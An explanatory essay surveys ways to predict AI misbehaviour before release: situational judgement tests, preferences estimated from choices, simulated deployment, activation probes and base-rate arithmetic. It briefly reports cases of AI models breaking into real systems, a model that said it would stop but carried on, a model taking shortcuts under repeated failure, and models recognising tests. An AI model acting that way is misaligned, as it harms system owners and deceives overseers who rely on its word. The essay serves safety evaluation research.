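A situational judgement test describes a realistic situation and asks the respondent to choose a response. Employers give these tests to job applicants, and the results predict people's job performance. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) built one about police work for language models. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO trait. GPT-4.1 then produced variations by changing details such as urgency and threat level.

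The researchers gave the test mainly to a small model, Gemma 3 4B, playing invented police officers, and used a statistical model to turn the choices into trait scores. The agreeableness score had a correlation of 0.70 with results on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for agreeableness measured by an ordinary questionnaire. But traits that correlated with better EmoBench results, including agreeableness, also correlated with worse results on TruthfulQA.

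This comparison is mostly between characters played by one model, and it doesn't test whether the scores predict harm, because EmoBench and TruthfulQA are exams and all six responses in each scenario are meant to be reasonable. The scenario explained 38.9% of the variation in choices, while the average effect of the character explained 3.8%. Yost and colleagues don't think the remaining variation is mostly random. Much of it may come from particular characters reacting to particular scenarios, like the "if... then" patterns that Mischel proposed for people, and a trait score leaves these out.

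Even a well-written scenario only tests which description of an action a model chooses, which may differ from what the model does. Anthropic questioned a research model after a break-in. The model usually indicated that it would stop if its target were real, but then carried on.

### Preferences estimated from choices

Instead of taking each choice at face value, researchers can look for a set of preferences that would explain many choices at once. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with medical diagnoses. They asked models how likely it was that a patient had a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. Let p be the probability of disease, c_FN the cost of missing it and c_FP the cost of a false alarm. A model that can't defer and wants to minimise the expected cost should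 diagnose the disease when:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A model that diagnoses a disease once its probability reaches 20% weighs a missed disease four times as heavily as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues found that preferences estimated this way described the models' decisions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

Some evidence also connects estimated preferences with safety. According to Slama and colleagues, Chiu and colleagues found in 2025 that the values models prioritised in difficult choices were related to their results on HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. The study compared models with one another, which is the comparison a company choosing a model needs. However, complying with a harmful request is different from doing harm that nobody asked for.

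An October 2026 experiment shows that estimated preferences can be very poor predictors of what a model does in a new setting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open models 15 simple choice tasks, such as dividing money with somebody else or giving some up to help the environment. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew. In one game, players could contribute to a shared fund. In another, both could lose money if their contributions fell short, and in the third, they drew on a shared resource that could collapse.

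The researchers described preferences in both settings with the same function, shown here without a constant factor:

U = θ_m · [(1 − θ_a) · X + θ_a · Y] − θ_eq · |X − Y| + θ_env · E

X is the model's money, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env set the importance of money, equality and the environment. Altruism, θ_a, runs from 0 for a model that values only its own money to 1 for one that values only its partner's. The researchers also allowed for mistakes and short-sighted planning, so that a bad move wouldn't automatically count as selfish.

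Suppose contributing a token costs the model 0.4 and earns its partner 0.6, and only money matters. The contribution changes U by −0.4 · (1 − θ_a) + 0.6 · θ_a, which simplifies to θ_a − 0.4. A model with altruism of 0.5 should contribute, while one with altruism of 0 should keep the token.

Abels and colleagues found roughly this difference. With no persona, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5 in the simple tasks but close to 0 in every game. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the simple tasks had predicted.

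A model's behaviour in one game usually predicted its behaviour in another at least as accurately as assuming it was a perfect planner with the preferences the researchers had intended. But the models had the same persona prompt in both games, which makes consistent behaviour more likely. Even so, a persona told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.985 in the game about avoiding a loss and 0.423 in the one about a shared resource.

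Context can change the results of simple tasks too. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models preferred to split money equally, but moved towards maximising their own payoff when the prompt hid the social context.

Forced choices between similar options are also hard to interpret. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presented each pair of options in both orders. When one option was clearly better, the models always chose it. When the two were about equally good, the models chose the same position both times in 42% of cases. Random choices would give 50%, so these answers may contain very little information about preferences.

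### Sampling behaviour directly

The most straightforward way to predict a model's behaviour is to observe it in conditions close to real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. Researchers take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's reply and have the new model write one instead. They then count how often the new replies contain undesired behaviour. After the release, they can compare this forecast with the new model's behaviour in real use.

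*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested forecasts for GPT-5.4 on types of undesired behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests based on deliberately challenging prompts, which is barely better than chance. In 8 of 11 cases, its estimate of the new rate was also more accurate than the previous model's rate. The number of cases is small, but the study compares forecasts with real use, which few others do.

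Models are also less likely to recognise a test when the conversations are realistic. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed awareness of being evaluated about as often in simulated conversations as in real ones, but more often in traditional tests.

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's conversations, but they can use public ones. When OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chats, to predict rates of undesired behaviour, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65. For 95% of the predictions, the actual rate was within a factor of about 11 of the predicted rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but not to distinguish a failure that happens once in 10,000 messages from one that happens five times.

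Very rare harm is the biggest problem for direct sampling. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit of OpenAI's method at one case in 200,000 messages. If a model does something disastrous once in a million messages, a sample of 200,000 has only an 18% chance of including a case. A service that handles 100 million messages a day would have about 100 cases daily.

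Old conversations may also lack the situation that leads to harm. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after a configuration mistake gave them internet access, and ordinary chats probably wouldn't have included those conditions. Tests such as PropensityBench create dangerous situations on purpose, but they can't show how often those situations would arise in ordinary use. Developers therefore need both kinds of test.

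### Readings of internal activity

A model's internal activity might give a warning before anything harmful appears in its output. Researchers often look for such warnings with a linear probe. They record the activity, h, in many situations and label each one with what the model did next. They then find weights w and a constant b for a score:

s = w · h + b

The researchers want s to be high before one kind of behaviour and low before another. They test the probe on situations they didn't use to build it.

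Probes can predict some choices well enough to be useful. A probe produced the direction that predicted Gemma 3 27B's choices between tasks, and according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, probes also predicted the choices of Qwen 3.5 122B. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports that steering affected Gemma's choices between a harmful and a harmless task about as much as its other choices. Choosing a harmful task from a pair is closer to misconduct than agreeing with a statement about oneself, but still a single choice in an artificial setting.

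Activity linked to emotions has a more direct connection with misconduct in Claude Mythos Preview. *Overview* reports that activity associated with negative emotions rose when the model failed repeatedly, and that in some cases the model settled for a shortcut when activity linked to "desperate" peaked. To use such a peak as an alarm, developers would also need to know how often it occurs without misconduct afterwards.

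Another approach tries to calculate in advance when a conversation will go wrong. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) represents the conversation so far as a vector A, typical good output as B and typical bad output as D. The next output is good if A is more similar to B than to D, meaning that A · B is greater than A · D. Each good output then becomes part of the conversation and changes the comparison. In a simplified version that just adds the vectors together, the output turns bad after n good ones when:

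(A + nB) · D > (A + nB) · B

If A · B is 5, A · D is 2, B · B is 4 and B · D is 4.5, the two sides are equal at n = 6, so the seventh good output is the last. A conversation can therefore look harmless for several turns even though the outcome is already predictable. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) used one formula, without adjustments, on models from the size of GPT-2 to Pythia-12B. These models are old and small, so the results may not apply to a current agent that uses tools.

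The biggest risk with internal readings is that they detect something other than what researchers think. A probe trained on examples of misconduct may respond to the topic or particular words, just as word vectors alone could identify the emotion in a story. Even an accurate probe mainly helps stop an action that is about to happen. Developers still have to run a model in realistic situations to estimate before release how often it will misbehave. For closed models, usually only the developer can read the internal activity.

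### When harm is rare

A test can be fairly accurate and still be a poor basis for rejecting systems. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 model configurations (combinations of model, prompt and tools) act harmfully. A personality test catches 60% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
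| Flagged | 12 | 196 | 208 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 784 | 792 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 12 of the 208 flagged configurations are harmful, or about 6%. In general, if a share p of all configurations is harmful, the test catches a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then:

share of flagged configurations that are harmful = s · p / (s · p + f · (1 − p))

A company that rejected every flagged configuration would block 12 harmful ones and 196 harmless ones. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.2% for half of the flagged configurations to be harmful.

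Approving every configuration that the test doesn't flag would also be risky. Eight harmful configurations pass the test, so 1% of those not flagged are harmful, compared with 2% of all configurations. Passing configurations are therefore half as likely to be harmful, but even one harmful agent could delete a company's records.

The example's error rates are also favourable to personality tests. If scores follow a bell curve among both harmful and harmless configurations, these error rates mean that the two groups' average scores differ by about 1.1 standard deviations. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the correlation between score and harm would be about 0.48. In Contreras's study, the self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of behaviour.

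A weak test can still help decide which configurations to examine first. Suppose the company gives the 208 configurations flagged by the questionnaire a thorough behavioural test that catches 90% of harmful configurations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If the two tests make unrelated errors, the behavioural test will flag about 11 harmful configurations and four harmless ones. The company runs about a fifth as many expensive tests as it would if it tested every configuration this way, but it misses the eight harmful configurations that passed the questionnaire. If a mistake would be serious, every configuration needs the behavioural test.

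### What regulators and developers use

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, treats a model's propensities as a possible source of risk, alongside its capabilities and circumstances such as access to tools. It defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns", which sounds much like a definition of traits.

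However, its ten examples are tendencies to behave badly or unreliably, such as discriminatory bias, lawlessness, harmful resistance to having goals changed, and colluding with other AI systems. They don't include broad personality traits such as agreeableness.

Developers who sign the code must also make sure that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results hold outside the test. They must test the model under conditions that match its expected use, including its tools, and minimise the risk that it deceives them. Evaluators should have access to the model's internal activity where appropriate. A personality questionnaire alone would have trouble meeting these standards, since it involves no tools and its scores have rarely predicted behaviour.

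Some recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, include psychological assessments. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on interviews with the model, signs of emotion in its internal activity, its preferences between tasks, and an assessment by a clinical psychiatrist. According to *Overview*, the psychiatrist found psychological defences in 2% of the model's responses, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.

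These sections are in the part of the card about the model's welfare, so they aren't meant to forecast misconduct. Anthropic based its summary of Claude Mythos 5's alignment on tests of behaviour. OpenAI likewise uses its simulated conversations in safety reviews before release, along with targeted tests and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour.

### A cheap probe of self-presentation

Questionnaires are still worth using because they take so little computation. A 300-item personality test needs 300 very short answers, whereas Abels and colleagues aimed to collect 1,400 runs of each game, some with several rounds, for each model and persona. A developer could easily repeat a questionnaire after every update, but might not have the resources to run a full set of agent tests each time.

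How a model presents itself also matters apart from what it would do as an agent, because people who talk to a companion chatbot may react to its claims to be caring or ruthless. If a company wants its chatbot to sound calm and modest, a questionnaire is a reasonable first check of whether its persona prompt has worked.

Response bias is also less of a problem when developers compare a model with its own earlier version, as long as the questionnaire is balanced. They should give the questionnaire both with and without the prompt the model will be deployed with. An unexpected change in the answers, like the one in models fine-tuned on risky choices, can be a reason to run behavioural tests sooner. Developers should still run the tests if the answers don't change, because safe and unsafe models can give the same answers, as they did on PropensityBench.
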